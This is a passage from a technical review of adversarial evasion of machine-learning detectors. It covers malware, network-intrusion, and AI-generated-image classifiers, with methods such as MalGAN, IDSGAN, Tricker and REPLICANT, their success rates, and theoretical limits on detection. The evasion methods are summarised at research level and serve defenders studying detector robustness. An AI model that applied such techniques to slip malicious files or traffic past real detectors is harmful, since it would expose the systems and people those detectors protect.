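MalGAN's attacker also has unusually good access to the detector. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) criticises the assumption that attackers know the detector's whole feature space, and notes that MalGAN runs the detector inside its own training program, which would be inconvenient for a real attacker. Hu and Tan had already suggested that an attacker could discover the type of features by altering test files and checking whether the detector's output changes. This would show that a detector uses function names, but finding the exact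 list of 160 would take more work.

The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. When the attacker and detector shared training data, MalGAN trained on about 32,000 malware programs. If it altered each program once per epoch for the roughly 40 epochs it took the random forest's detection rate to approach zero, the detector had to label about 1.3 million altered programs. This is easy when the detector runs on the researcher's own computer, but a company that offers its detector as an online service could limit the queries or notice them.

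### Keeping network attacks intact

Adding features to malware, rather than removing them, is a simple way to avoid breaking the program. There is no equally simple rule for network traffic, because most of its features are quantities, such as the duration of a connection, that can go up or down. In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) instead divided the features into those that make the traffic an attack and those they considered incidental, and let their generator change only the incidental ones.

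The experiment used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each connection by 41 features in four groups: basic properties of the connection, its content, traffic over the past two seconds, and traffic over the past 100 connections. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine with traffic, the basic properties and the two-second statistics stayed fixed. For attacks that try to gain access to a machine, the basic properties and the content stayed fixed.

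The rest of the method resembles MalGAN. A substitute learns from the detector's answers, and the generator learns to lower the substitute's score. The losses are simpler, because IDSGAN follows the Wasserstein GAN, a variant designed to make training more stable. Its substitute outputs a score S rather than a probability, and no logarithms are needed:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{passed}}\big[S(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{flagged}}\big[S(x)\big], \qquad L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\big[S(G(m, z))\big]$$

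Lin, Shi and Xue then repeated the attack with more features fixed. For denial of service, they added twelve, roughly half of those that had been free. These are the detection rates:

| Detector | Original attacks | Only essential features fixed | Twelve more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84.94% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| Decision tree | 75.13% | 0.38% | 10.49% |
| Support vector machine | 82.37% | 0.04% | 25.66% |
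| Random forest | 73.28% | 1.32% | 25.98% |
| Logistic regression | 79.85% | 1.23% | 34.00% |
| Neural network | 82.70% | 1.56% | 48.44% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22% | 0.92% | 70.97% |

On average, the detectors caught 79% of the original attacks, 1% of the altered attacks when the generator could not change the essential features, and 31% when it could not change twelve more. With those twelve also fixed, the nearest-neighbour detector, which labels a connection according to the most similar ones in its training data, recovered almost completely, while naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent, did not recover at all. The twelve features were chosen at random, once, so a different twelve might have led to a different ranking of the detectors. The results for attacks that try to gain access are less informative, because the detectors caught at most 13% of them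 before the generator altered anything.

An attacker may not be able to change the free features at will. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) argues that IDSGAN changes them without restriction, which can easily produce invalid traffic, and that the essential features of an attack can differ between networks. Some of the free features also summarise other connections. To change a statistic about the past 100 connections, an attacker would have to change those connections, not just the record of the current one. IDSGAN's experiments altered records in the dataset and sent no traffic.

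Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, used much tighter constraints in a study of networks of internet-connected devices. Their attacker can directly change three features: how long an exchange lasts, and how many packets and bytes the attacker sends. Totals and rates must then change to match. The replies, the protocol and the port numbers stay the same. The attacker never queries the real detector and instead builds a substitute from separate data.

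Their attack uses a formula rather than a trained generator. The formula moves the three features in increasingly large steps towards their average values in legitimate traffic, until the substitute labels the traffic harmless. The detectors had scored above 90% on ordinary test data. On the altered attacks, their average detection rates were 49% for nearest neighbours, 52% for a decision tree, 53% for a random forest and 64% for XGBoost.

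At these rates, a defender would miss about half of the attacks from an opponent who adjusts three features and never queries the detector. The attacker did have one advantage, because the substitute's data came from the other half of the defender's own dataset. Debicha and colleagues did not run a trained generator under the same constraints, so their results don't show whether one would have done better. Generators and other learned attacks can work within such limits, though. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents a system that learns by trial and error which changes to make. It restricts those changes and penalizes any that make the attack less effective.

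### Reusable generators and attacks on single inputs

Once trained, a generator can alter a new input in one step, while a search has to start again for each input. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) measures this advantage against detectors that distinguish AI-made images from real photographs. Its generator, Tricker, takes an AI-made image and returns a slightly altered version that the detector should accept as real.

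Tricker trains against a frozen detector with this loss, where x is the original image and x̃ the altered one:

$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{RMSE}(x, \tilde{x})$$

The first term measures how far the detector's output p is from the target q, which gives probability 1 to "real" and 0 to "fake". This simplifies to −log p(real | x̃), which is small when the detector gives "real" a high probability. The second term, the root-mean-square difference between the images, penalises visible changes. The weights α and β balance the two terms. In one test, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time by the third pass through the data with a low β, compared with about 82% with a high β.

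In the main test, the attacker has full access to the detector, including its gradients, so it needs no substitute detector. The attacker in MalGAN had much less access. Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each combination of four detectors and five image models, using 4,000 images for training and 2,000 others for testing. They compared Tricker with MIG and MuMoDIG, two methods that follow the detector's gradients separately for each image.

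| Attack | Fake images detected, full access | Fake images detected by other detectors | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.36% | 90.36% | – |
| Tricker | 0.71% | 67.96% | 0.013 s |
| MIG | 1.56% | 45.8% | 0.37–15.78 s |
| MuMoDIG | 0.35% | 51.1% | 0.49–5.55 s |

With full access to the detectors, all three attacks defeat them almost completely, and the generator's advantage is speed. Training it takes under two and a half hours on average, so it saves time overall only when there are enough images to attack. That threshold is the training time divided by the time saved on each image. For the detector D³, training took about 9,600 seconds and Tricker saved 15.77 seconds per image compared with MIG, so Tricker became faster overall after 608 images. For GramNet, a detector whose gradients are quick to compute, the threshold was 7,956 images.

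The generator did worse against detectors it was not trained on. On average, they caught about 68% of its images, compared with about half for the other methods. The results varied widely depending on which detector was used for training and which for testing. When the attack also had to handle images from unfamiliar image models, GramNet caught only 6.20% of the images from a Tricker trained against another detector, RINE, while RINE caught 96.36% of the images from a Tricker trained against GramNet.

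Awad and colleagues also tested whether a Tricker trained on images from one image model works on images from another, with the detector unchanged. For each image model, they averaged the results of the four Trickers trained on the others. The attack still worked well in most cases, which suggests that the generator had learned weaknesses of the detector rather than quirks of one image model. In one exception, D³ still caught 42.58% of altered images from BigGAN, an older GAN, when the Trickers had been trained only on other models' images.

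Ordinary image processing weakened Tricker too. After JPEG compression, the detector Tricker was trained against caught 32.15% of Tricker's images, but only 0.46% of MIG's. Even without an attack, compression reduced the detectors' average detection rate from 90.36% to 55.07%.

These comparisons don't hold the permitted changes constant. MIG and MuMoDIG could change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, while Tricker had no such cap, only a penalty on the average change. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on malware evasion often has this problem. A new attack tends to combine a new strategy with a new set of permitted changes, so nobody can tell which made it succeed.

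McFadden and colleagues gave every attack the same set of possible changes, which insert pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malware. Their own attack, REPLICANT, is a policy, a neural network that learns by trial and error which piece to insert next and when to submit the result. Like a generative model, it is trained once and then reused, though it isn't one in the usual sense. It trains against a substitute detector and then has up to 20 attempts per program against the real one, which returns only a label. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 pairings of substitute and real detectors, using only malware that the detectors caught in its original form.

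REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the detectors, compared with 65.2% for the best method that optimises each program separately. A version that randomly chose its changes and when to submit reached 59.4%, so most of the success came from the permitted changes and the 20 attempts. The learned strategy added about 19 percentage points. When the substitute and the target had the same design, the best per-program method did as well as REPLICANT against three of the seven detectors.

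Reusing the policy against the real detector worked much better than reusing the programs it had already generated. When McFadden and colleagues saved the programs that had fooled the substitute and sent them to the real detector unchanged, only 43.3% evaded it. Part of the difference comes from extra attempts, because the policy can keep changing a program after the detector flags it, while a saved program is sent only once. On average, the policy's success rate passed that of the saved programs within three queries.

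## Why the detector misses generated attacks

Four mechanisms can make a detector miss generated attacks. Several may act at once, but each would show up in a different experiment:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | The training attacks fill a small part of the space of possible attacks, so nothing fixes the detector's boundary elsewhere | Training on a wider range of other attacks restores detection, even with no examples from this generator |
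| Giveaway | The detector relies on a trace of the rule that made the training attacks | Detection of the hand-crafted attacks themselves collapses once somebody removes the trace |
| Search | The generator has used the detector's answers to find inputs that it misses | The same generator, trained without those answers, produces attacks that the detector catches |
| Overlap | The generated attacks have nearly the same features as legitimate inputs | Detectors of every design fail, even after training on these attacks |

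Acien and colleagues' swipe generator never received a detector's answers, so search cannot explain why its swipes were harder to catch. MalGAN does use search, but overlap probably mattered little there, because the random forest caught the altered malware again after retraining.

### Two limits on detection rates

The total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions are. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set A:

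$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A \,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common.

At a fixed threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs. Call this set A, and write H, G and L for the distributions of hand-crafted attacks, generated attacks and legitimate inputs. Then H(A) and G(A) are the two detection rates, and L(A) is the false positive rate. The distance is the largest difference over all sets, and A is one of those sets, so

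$$|H(A) - G(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(H, G), \qquad G(A) - L(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(G, L).$$

The first inequality means that detection rates on two kinds of attack differ by at most the distance between them. The second means that the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most the distance between the attacks and legitimate data. If that distance is 0.1 for generated attacks, a detector with 1% false positives catches at most 11% of them, regardless of its design or how much data it trains on.

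*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the second limit to text from language models. A detector can catch 90% of such text while flagging only 1% of human writing only if the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.89. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. It adds that a detector can reach the limit by flagging text that is more probable under the language model's distribution than under the human one. At false positive rates other than the one this rule produces, even the best detector may fall short of the limit.

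A detector trained on hand-crafted attacks may miss generated attacks that are very different from them, but not necessarily. The two kinds may have no inputs in common and still share the one feature the detector relies on.

The distance is also hard to measure. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies classifiers that are trained on one distribution and applied to another. It notes that a finite sample does not give an accurate estimate of the distance between arbitrary distributions. The distance also covers every possible set of attacks, but detectors of a given design can flag only some of those sets. The paper therefore restricts the distance to the sets they can flag, and estimates it by training a classifier of that design to separate the two samples. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the hand-crafted attacks and 10% of the generated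 ones, the restricted distance is about 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. (The paper's own measure is twice this number.) The estimate is too low if the trained classifier is much worse than the best one of that design.

### An example with two features

Suppose a detector uses two features that are independent and have a variance of 1 in every class. The classes differ only in their means, which are (0, 0) for legitimate inputs, (4, 0) for hand-crafted attacks and (1, 3) for generated attacks.

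The best detector for the hand-crafted attacks compares the density h of these attacks with the density l of legitimate inputs. For an input (x₁, x₂), the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log \frac{h(x)}{l(x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1^2 + x_2^2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big((x_1 - 4)^2 + x_2^2\big) = 4x_1 - 8.$$

The second feature cancels, so the best detector ignores it. The ratio exceeds 1 when x₁ is above 2, which makes 2 a natural threshold:

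| Input | Mean | Share flagged | Distance from legitimate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | (0, 0) | 2.3% | – |
| Hand-crafted attack | (4, 0) | 97.7% | 0.954 |
| Generated attack | (1, 3) | 15.9% | 0.886 |

The distances come from an exact formula that Devroye and colleagues quote for normal distributions with the same covariance. With unit variances, the formula reduces to 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the distance between the means and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

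Detection falls by 82 percentage points, although the generated attacks are nearly as far from legitimate data as the hand-crafted ones. The first limit allows a drop this large because the distance between the two kinds of attack is 0.966. Under the second limit, a detector with the same 2.3% false positive rate could catch up to 90.9% of the generated attacks. The best such detector, which gives the second feature three times the weight of the first, catches 87.7%. Even a one-class detector that flags every input more than 2.75 from the origin, which also gives 2.3% false positives, would catch about 72% of the generated attacks, compared with 15.9% for the detector trained on hand-crafted attacks. It would catch about 92% of the hand-crafted ones.

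Training on generated attacks could therefore recover up to 72 of the 82 points, but the detector would catch fewer hand-crafted attacks, and how many fewer depends on how the developer retrains it. No training can recover the other 10 points, the difference between 97.7% and 87.7%, at this false positive rate.

The best detection rate that the available features allow on the generated attacks divides any gap into two parts. Misses that keep the detector below that rate come from low coverage, giveaways or search, and suitable training examples can help. If the cause is search, the improvement may last only until the attacker retrains the generator. The misses that remain even at the best rate come from overlap. More training data does not reduce these, so the developer has to accept more false alarms, measure something new about each input, or judge several inputs together.

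Training can close its part of the gap only if a single detector of the chosen design can handle both hand-crafted and generated attacks. Ben-David and colleagues define the "ideal joint hypothesis" as the classifier of a given design with the lowest combined error on both distributions. If even this classifier does badly, the developer needs a more flexible design or two separate detectors.

### Training attacks that cover too little

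In the example, the hand-crafted attacks have the same value for the second feature as legitimate inputs, so that feature doesn't help the detector tell them apart during training. The detector then misses attacks that differ from legitimate inputs mainly in that feature.

Results on network traffic fit this pattern. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that intrusion detectors catch most attack classes they have not trained on, but fail on groups whose features differ markedly from those of the training attacks. Its own tests, which leave out one family of attacks at a time, had similar results. A detector is therefore more likely to catch a new attack if the attack departs from normal traffic in a way that some training attack also did.

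Real recordings can also have low coverage. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) found highly similar traffic in two widely used network datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw2020. It suggests that low diversity is common in hand-collected datasets.

A single generator has the same problem as hand-written rules. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, studied this with StyleGAN2, then among the best GANs at making pictures of faces. They trained many copies on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point, and then trained classifiers to tell the copies' pictures from real ones. A classifier had to train on pictures from several copies before it reliably recognised pictures from copies it had not seen. With enough copies it became extremely accurate,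 and Pathak and Dufour used 15 for the rest of their experiments. One copy was enough for good results with DCGAN, a smaller and older GAN trained on handwritten digits.

A one-class detector gives a rough check on how much the hand-crafted attacks cover. In the two-feature example, it beats the detector trained on hand-crafted attacks by a wide margin, because that detector has learned to ignore a feature that matters. On the GAN swipes, the detector trained on hand-crafted attacks did better, so those attacks must have covered part of what distinguishes GAN swipes from human ones.

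### Giveaways of the source

The numbers in the two-feature example would be the same if the first feature were a side effect of the rule, like the perfect straightness of the hand-crafted swipes, and unrelated to what makes something an attack. Nothing in the training data would distinguish the two cases.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In the paper's demonstration, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learns position instead of shape, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but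 no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other positions.

The network could have solved the original task by judging shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or looking at position. All three rules pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data, so such a test can't show which one the network uses. The diagonal of a train-test matrix therefore reveals little about giveaways. According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets don't solve the problem either, because the systematic biases remain.

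A giveaway can be unrelated to the content. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested five detectors of AI-made images on real and artificial faces. A check of the first 250 files in each class showed that all the real images shared one JPEG quantisation table and all the artificial images shared a different one. This table is the list of numbers that controls how coarsely the format stores detail. A program could sort these files perfectly by reading their headers, without examining the pixels.

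One of the five detectors had an AUC of 0.9961 on this set, but it is unclear how much of that came from traces of generation and how much from compression. Three of the five work on residual noise, which JPEG compression alters. The detectors' performance collapsed on a second set made of screenshots, where uniform rescaling and recompression had erased the compression difference between the classes. The detectors may have lost the compression cue or failed to transfer to a new kind of image. Recompressing the first set uniformly and retesting the detectors on it would separate the two explanations.

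*BIAS-ID* (2026) uses the term "transformation bias" for training data in which operations such as compression or resizing have left different low-level traces in real and generated images. It distinguishes this bias from a lack of robustness: a detector that merely lacks robustness makes more errors on compressed images, while a biased one may treat compression itself as a sign that an image is real or fake.

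Making a feature coarser can leave in place the clue that a detector learned to rely on in its training data. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) studied detectors for industrial devices that failed on traffic from other networks. The port number was a suspected cause because a model can memorise it, so the study grouped the ports into broad ranges and retrained the detectors. They still failed. The range that a decision tree relied on most was 96 times as common in the training attacks as in one of the other datasets, and 435 times as common as in a second.

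A more thorough remedy is to make each fake from a real example, so that the two differ little except in the traces of generation. Some developers of image detectors do this by passing real photographs through an image model's autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that this suppresses giveaways in content, size and file format, but that a single autoencoder reproduces too few of the traces that other image models leave.

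Detectors can also rely on traces left by the autoencoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studies photographs in which a model has replaced only one region, using controlled edits to separate what the model generated from how the whole image was processed. General-purpose detectors responded to autoencoder traces across the entire image and could not locate the generated region. An attacker might therefore evade them by removing those traces and keeping the fake content.

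### Generators that search for errors

Pathak and Dufour also provide an unusually clean test of search, because they kept the photographs and the GAN design fixed and changed only the generator's goal. After training classifiers on the first round of StyleGAN2 copies, they trained a second round from scratch with an extra term in the generator's loss:

$$L_G = -\Big[\log D(G(w)) + \phi \sum_j \log C_j(G(w))\Big]$$

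Here D is the GAN's own discriminator, w is the generator's input, and each C is a frozen classifier from an earlier round, which estimates the probability that a picture is real. The weight φ sets the importance of fooling the classifiers. They then trained new classifiers on pictures from the second round of generators, trained a third round of generators against both sets of classifiers, and so on.

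The table gives the share of generated pictures that the classifiers caught. To test generalisation, Pathak and Dufour used "sister" classifiers, which had the same design as those in the loss but were trained on pictures from different copies. Each correctly classified at least 95% of real photographs.

| Classifiers from | Generators, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
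| Round 0 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 2 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 3 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 4 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |

In the top row, detection drops from 99.3% to 2.8% once the generators train against a classifier. The generators had replaced one set of detectable traces with another. The next classifiers caught 99.6% of the same pictures, so overlap with real photographs does not explain the drop. By the second limit, the distance between these pictures and real photographs was at least 0.94. Greater realism does not explain the drop either, since the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 in all five rounds.

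Copies that trained separately made nearly the same exchange, so a classifier trained on some of them recognised the others. But the round-1 classifiers, which trained only on round-1 pictures, caught none of the originals, although the originals had been easy to detect.

Pathak and Dufour tried a second version in which the generators had to fool only the latest classifiers in each round. The generators then alternated between two sets of traces, so classifiers from two rounds earlier could detect them again.

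What a classifier learns also depends on its architecture. When generators were trained to fool one ResNet-50, other ResNet-50s caught only 5% of their pictures, while Inception-v3, a network of similar size, caught 51%. ResNet-50 caught 74% of the pictures from generators trained to fool Inception-v3. Even copies of the much smaller MobileNetV2 differed from one another. When a generator was trained to fool either of two of the ten copies, six of the others still caught at least 98% of its pictures. Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small network can learn only some of the available traces.

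Search did not always work. On the handwritten digits, DCGAN learned to fool the classifier in its loss but not the sister classifiers, and its digits became unrecognisable as φ increased. StyleGAN2 is now an old generator, and all these experiments used one design and one collection of faces at a time. They show that search alone can make a detector fail almost completely, but they don't show how often this happens.

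### Weaknesses that detectors share

Recent work on one family of image detectors suggests that combining detectors trained on different data can fail when they all depend on the same cue, because they then share a weakness.

Reconstruction-based detectors use the fact that an image model can usually rebuild its own pictures more accurately than real photographs. The simplest of them, AEROBLADE, passes a picture x through the encoder E and decoder D of an image model's autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes:

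$$\text{score}(x) = d\big(x, D(E(x))\big)$$

A low score suggests a fake. The method needs no training examples, so it cannot pick up giveaways from them.

A detector that judges images by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them can still be fooled, even if it needs no training. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used the autoencoder's gradients to find a small change that makes a fake harder to rebuild. They tested AEROBLADE and two later detectors on fakes from three image models. Changing each colour value by at most three or four steps out of 255 generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below. The attack also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. The tests used only 300 fakes and 100 real photographs.

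One of the later detectors has an optional second score that measures how well the image model can remove noise from the compressed picture. This score became more useful as the attack grew stronger, because the altered fakes no longer resembled what the model had learned. In a test on 100 pictures, the second score weakened the attack because it depended on a different cue from the first.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness across three reconstruction-based detectors and four image models. With full access to the detector, the attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero. When the researchers created changes to the images using one detector and tested them on another that used a different method, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, averaged over all pairings of image models in the training data.

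Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors were putting nearly all the altered pictures into one class. On a balanced test set, this gives about 50% accuracy whichever class it is, the same as random guessing. These averages therefore show that the detectors could no longer separate the classes, but not that half the fakes went undetected, since a detector that labels every picture fake misses none of them.

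Adversarial training helped one of the two detectors that could be trained. For DIRE, which measures reconstruction errors in the pixels, accuracy on attacked pictures stayed at 0% for three image models and reached 3.4% for the fourth. For LaRE², which works on compressed pictures, it reached 90.3% for one image model but only 23.1% to 38.5% for the others. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the feature each detector relies on. DIRE's reconstruction errors are small, and the attack changed them by about 90% of their original size. More training examples help little if the attack can overwhelm the feature that the detector measures, even when other features of the picture would still allow detection.

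Both studies search for a separate change to each picture instead of training a generator. A generator trained against such a detector could presumably exploit the same weakness, but neither study tested this.

### Overlap with legitimate data

A detector may fail simply because it is poor, so failure alone cannot prove overlap. But by the second limit, if a detector has detection rate t and false positive rate f, the distance is at least t − f. The detector that Acien and colleagues trained on GAN swipes had an equal error rate of 0.8%, so it caught 99.2% of the fakes with 0.8% false positives. The distance between GAN swipes and human ones is therefore at least about 0.98, and overlap explains almost none of the gap they measured.

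The evidence is much weaker for PCGAN, the attack on power grids by Islam and colleagues. The best group of detectors caught 23% of its attacks with roughly 5% false positives, which shows only that the average distance is at least about 0.18. It could be far higher.

Devroye and colleagues note that applying a function to data can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions. A detector's features may therefore overlap for attacks and normal data even when the underlying files or traffic are easy to tell apart. The rule also helps explain why the physics-informed detectors in the power-grid study caught random attacks that the ordinary ones missed. Their extra features are a function of the readings and cannot have increased the distance, so the difference was already in the readings and the ordinary detectors had failed to find it.

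Better generators could make overlap more common. Sadasivan and colleagues compared human-written web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. The distance between the two kinds of text was too hard to estimate directly, so they sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance shrank as the model grew. However, merging words into groups can hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

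Judging several inputs together can overcome a small distance. If n independent inputs all come from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections grows with n. Chakraborty and colleagues give the rate as

$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-n I + o(n)}$$

where I, the Chernoff information, is a positive number that depends on how different the two distributions are. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means 0.25 apart, the distance is 0.10 for one input, 0.79 for 100 and 0.99 for 400. A website that cannot classify a single swipe or post might therefore still identify an account from several hundred of them. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that a bot made all of them or none. An attacker who mixes a bot's activity with a person's would weaken the signal, and one who needs only a single malicious file to get through never provides a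 collection to judge.

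## Choosing the attacks to train on

A developer can make attacks for training by altering feature vectors, which standard software often does in a fraction of a second. Altering real programs, traffic or text and checking that the results still work takes more effort. The altered vectors often don't correspond to anything an attacker could send, but training on them sometimes helps anyway.

### Four conditions for a realistic attack

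Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real objects has to meet:

| Condition | What it requires | A change that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | Giving a pixel a value above 255 |
| Preserved function | The altered object passes the same tests as the original | Removing a function call that the malware needs |
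| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object finds nothing odd | Writing "pKorly" for "poorly" in a film review |
| Survival of preprocessing | Automatic cleaning leaves the change in place | Requesting permissions that an Android app never uses, which a simple program can strip out |

The second condition relies on tests because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. The third often needs human judges.

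Meeting these conditions can change features that the attacker never meant to change. To add one function call to a program, for instance, the attacker may also have to supply valid parameters and import other code. If x is the original feature vector and δ the intended change, the altered program T(z) has the features

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η stands for the side effects. They can make the program look more suspicious or less, and the same inserted code can have different side effects in two different programs. Training examples made in feature space usually leave η out.

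Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if some permitted change to its feature vector also fools the detector. A detector that withstood every permitted change to its features would therefore withstand every real attack. Training on altered feature vectors may not achieve this, because it covers only the changes that the chosen attack finds, and real attacks may lie far from those.

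### When the label is wrong

If a generator alters malware so much that it no longer does harm, labelling the result as an attack teaches the detector to flag similar harmless programs. A feature vector that no real object could have is less of a problem, because no legitimate input will match it exactly.

The risk also depends on whether the label describes where a sample came from or what it does. A swipe made by a bot is a bot swipe however human it looks, but a program is malware only if it does something malicious. Generated malware and network attacks therefore need a check that is unnecessary for generated swipes, such as the comparison with real attacks that Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues used for their counter readings.

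Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured the damage done by the opposite labelling error, marking working attacks as harmless. They altered Windows malware with five published tools and added the results to a detector's training data. On data sorted by malware family, 26.1% of the altered malware evaded the original detector. When mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% evaded the resulting detector. The F1 score on ordinary test data, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.996 in both cases, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

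Adding the same kind of samples with correct labels made evasion harder. On the family data, the added samples still helped when 10% of them were mislabelled, but not when 20% were. On a more varied dataset, sorted by type of malware, they helped even with 20% mislabelled. These limits may not hold when attacks that don't work are labelled as attacks, an error that would tend to cause false alarms rather than misses.

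Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, so some of their "correct" labels may have been wrong too. One of the tools, Pesidious, uses a GAN to produce harmless-looking file sections and lists of imported functions. Across the two datasets, it produced 2,475 files that duplicated its output for a different input, and returned 502 files unchanged. Košťál and Jureček removed these from the dataset they published, but only after running the training experiments.

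Checking that altered malware still works takes repeated runs, because malware can behave differently from one run to the next. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) ran original and altered malware five times each and found the behaviour intact in 89% of cases. They regard this figure as a lower bound because of that variation.

### Training on cheap attacks and testing on realistic ones

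Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared training on realistic examples with training on unrealistic ones, which take less compute to produce, across three tasks. The study, published in 2023, is a few years old, and none of its attacks comes from a generative model. They all search for a suitable change to each input, and some use gradients to find it.

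| Task | Attack | Method | Realistic | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Changes characters in important words | No | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS | Replaces important words with synonyms | Yes | 0.57 |
| Text | TextFooler | Replaces important words with synonyms | Yes | 0.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | Follows the gradient freely | No | 0.12 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Follows the gradient and keeps related features consistent | Yes | 0.95 |
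| Malware | PGD | Follows the gradient freely | No | 0.002 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | Evolves feature vectors within written rules | No | 36 |
| Malware | AIMED | Evolves real files and runs them in a sandbox | Yes | 45.3 |

The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the fastest attack on the same task. AIMED took 45.3 seconds per malware program, or about 19 hours for the 1,500 programs that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for retraining, while PGD took three seconds for all of them. MoEvA2 is almost as slow as AIMED but can't guarantee that a working file with the required features exists. Realistic attacks also take more engineering, since somebody has to write the transformations or rules and run live malware in isolation.

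For text, the researchers trained a language model called DistilBERT for one pass on ordinary data and four on altered text. The table shows its accuracy on text altered by each realistic attack:

| Dataset | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
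| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics (AG News) | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News topics (AG News) | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Unrealistic examples helped every time, but less than realistic ones. Training for 20 passes instead of five, with about four times as many DeepWordBug examples, did not close the gap. The PWWS rows are the fairer comparison, because neither model had trained on that attack. The model trained on TextFooler still did better on PWWS, though both attacks swap synonyms. Even the best model classified fewer than half of the altered texts correctly.

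A spelling corrector removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples, compared with 7.31% of the TextFooler ones. If developers correct spelling before classifying a text, training on DeepWordBug would add little protection against that attack, because its changes would rarely reach the classifier.

On botnet traffic, training on PGD, which needs less computation, worked as well as training on FENCE, which produces realistic attacks. The detector for a botnet called Neris caught none of the FENCE attacks after ordinary training and all of them after training on either PGD or FENCE. On two other botnets, Rbot and Virut, detection rose from 84.85% and 70.84%, respectively, to 100% with either kind of training. Examples can therefore be useful for training even if they could never occur in real traffic. None of the PGD examples obeyed the rules that real traffic has to follow, for example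 that total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

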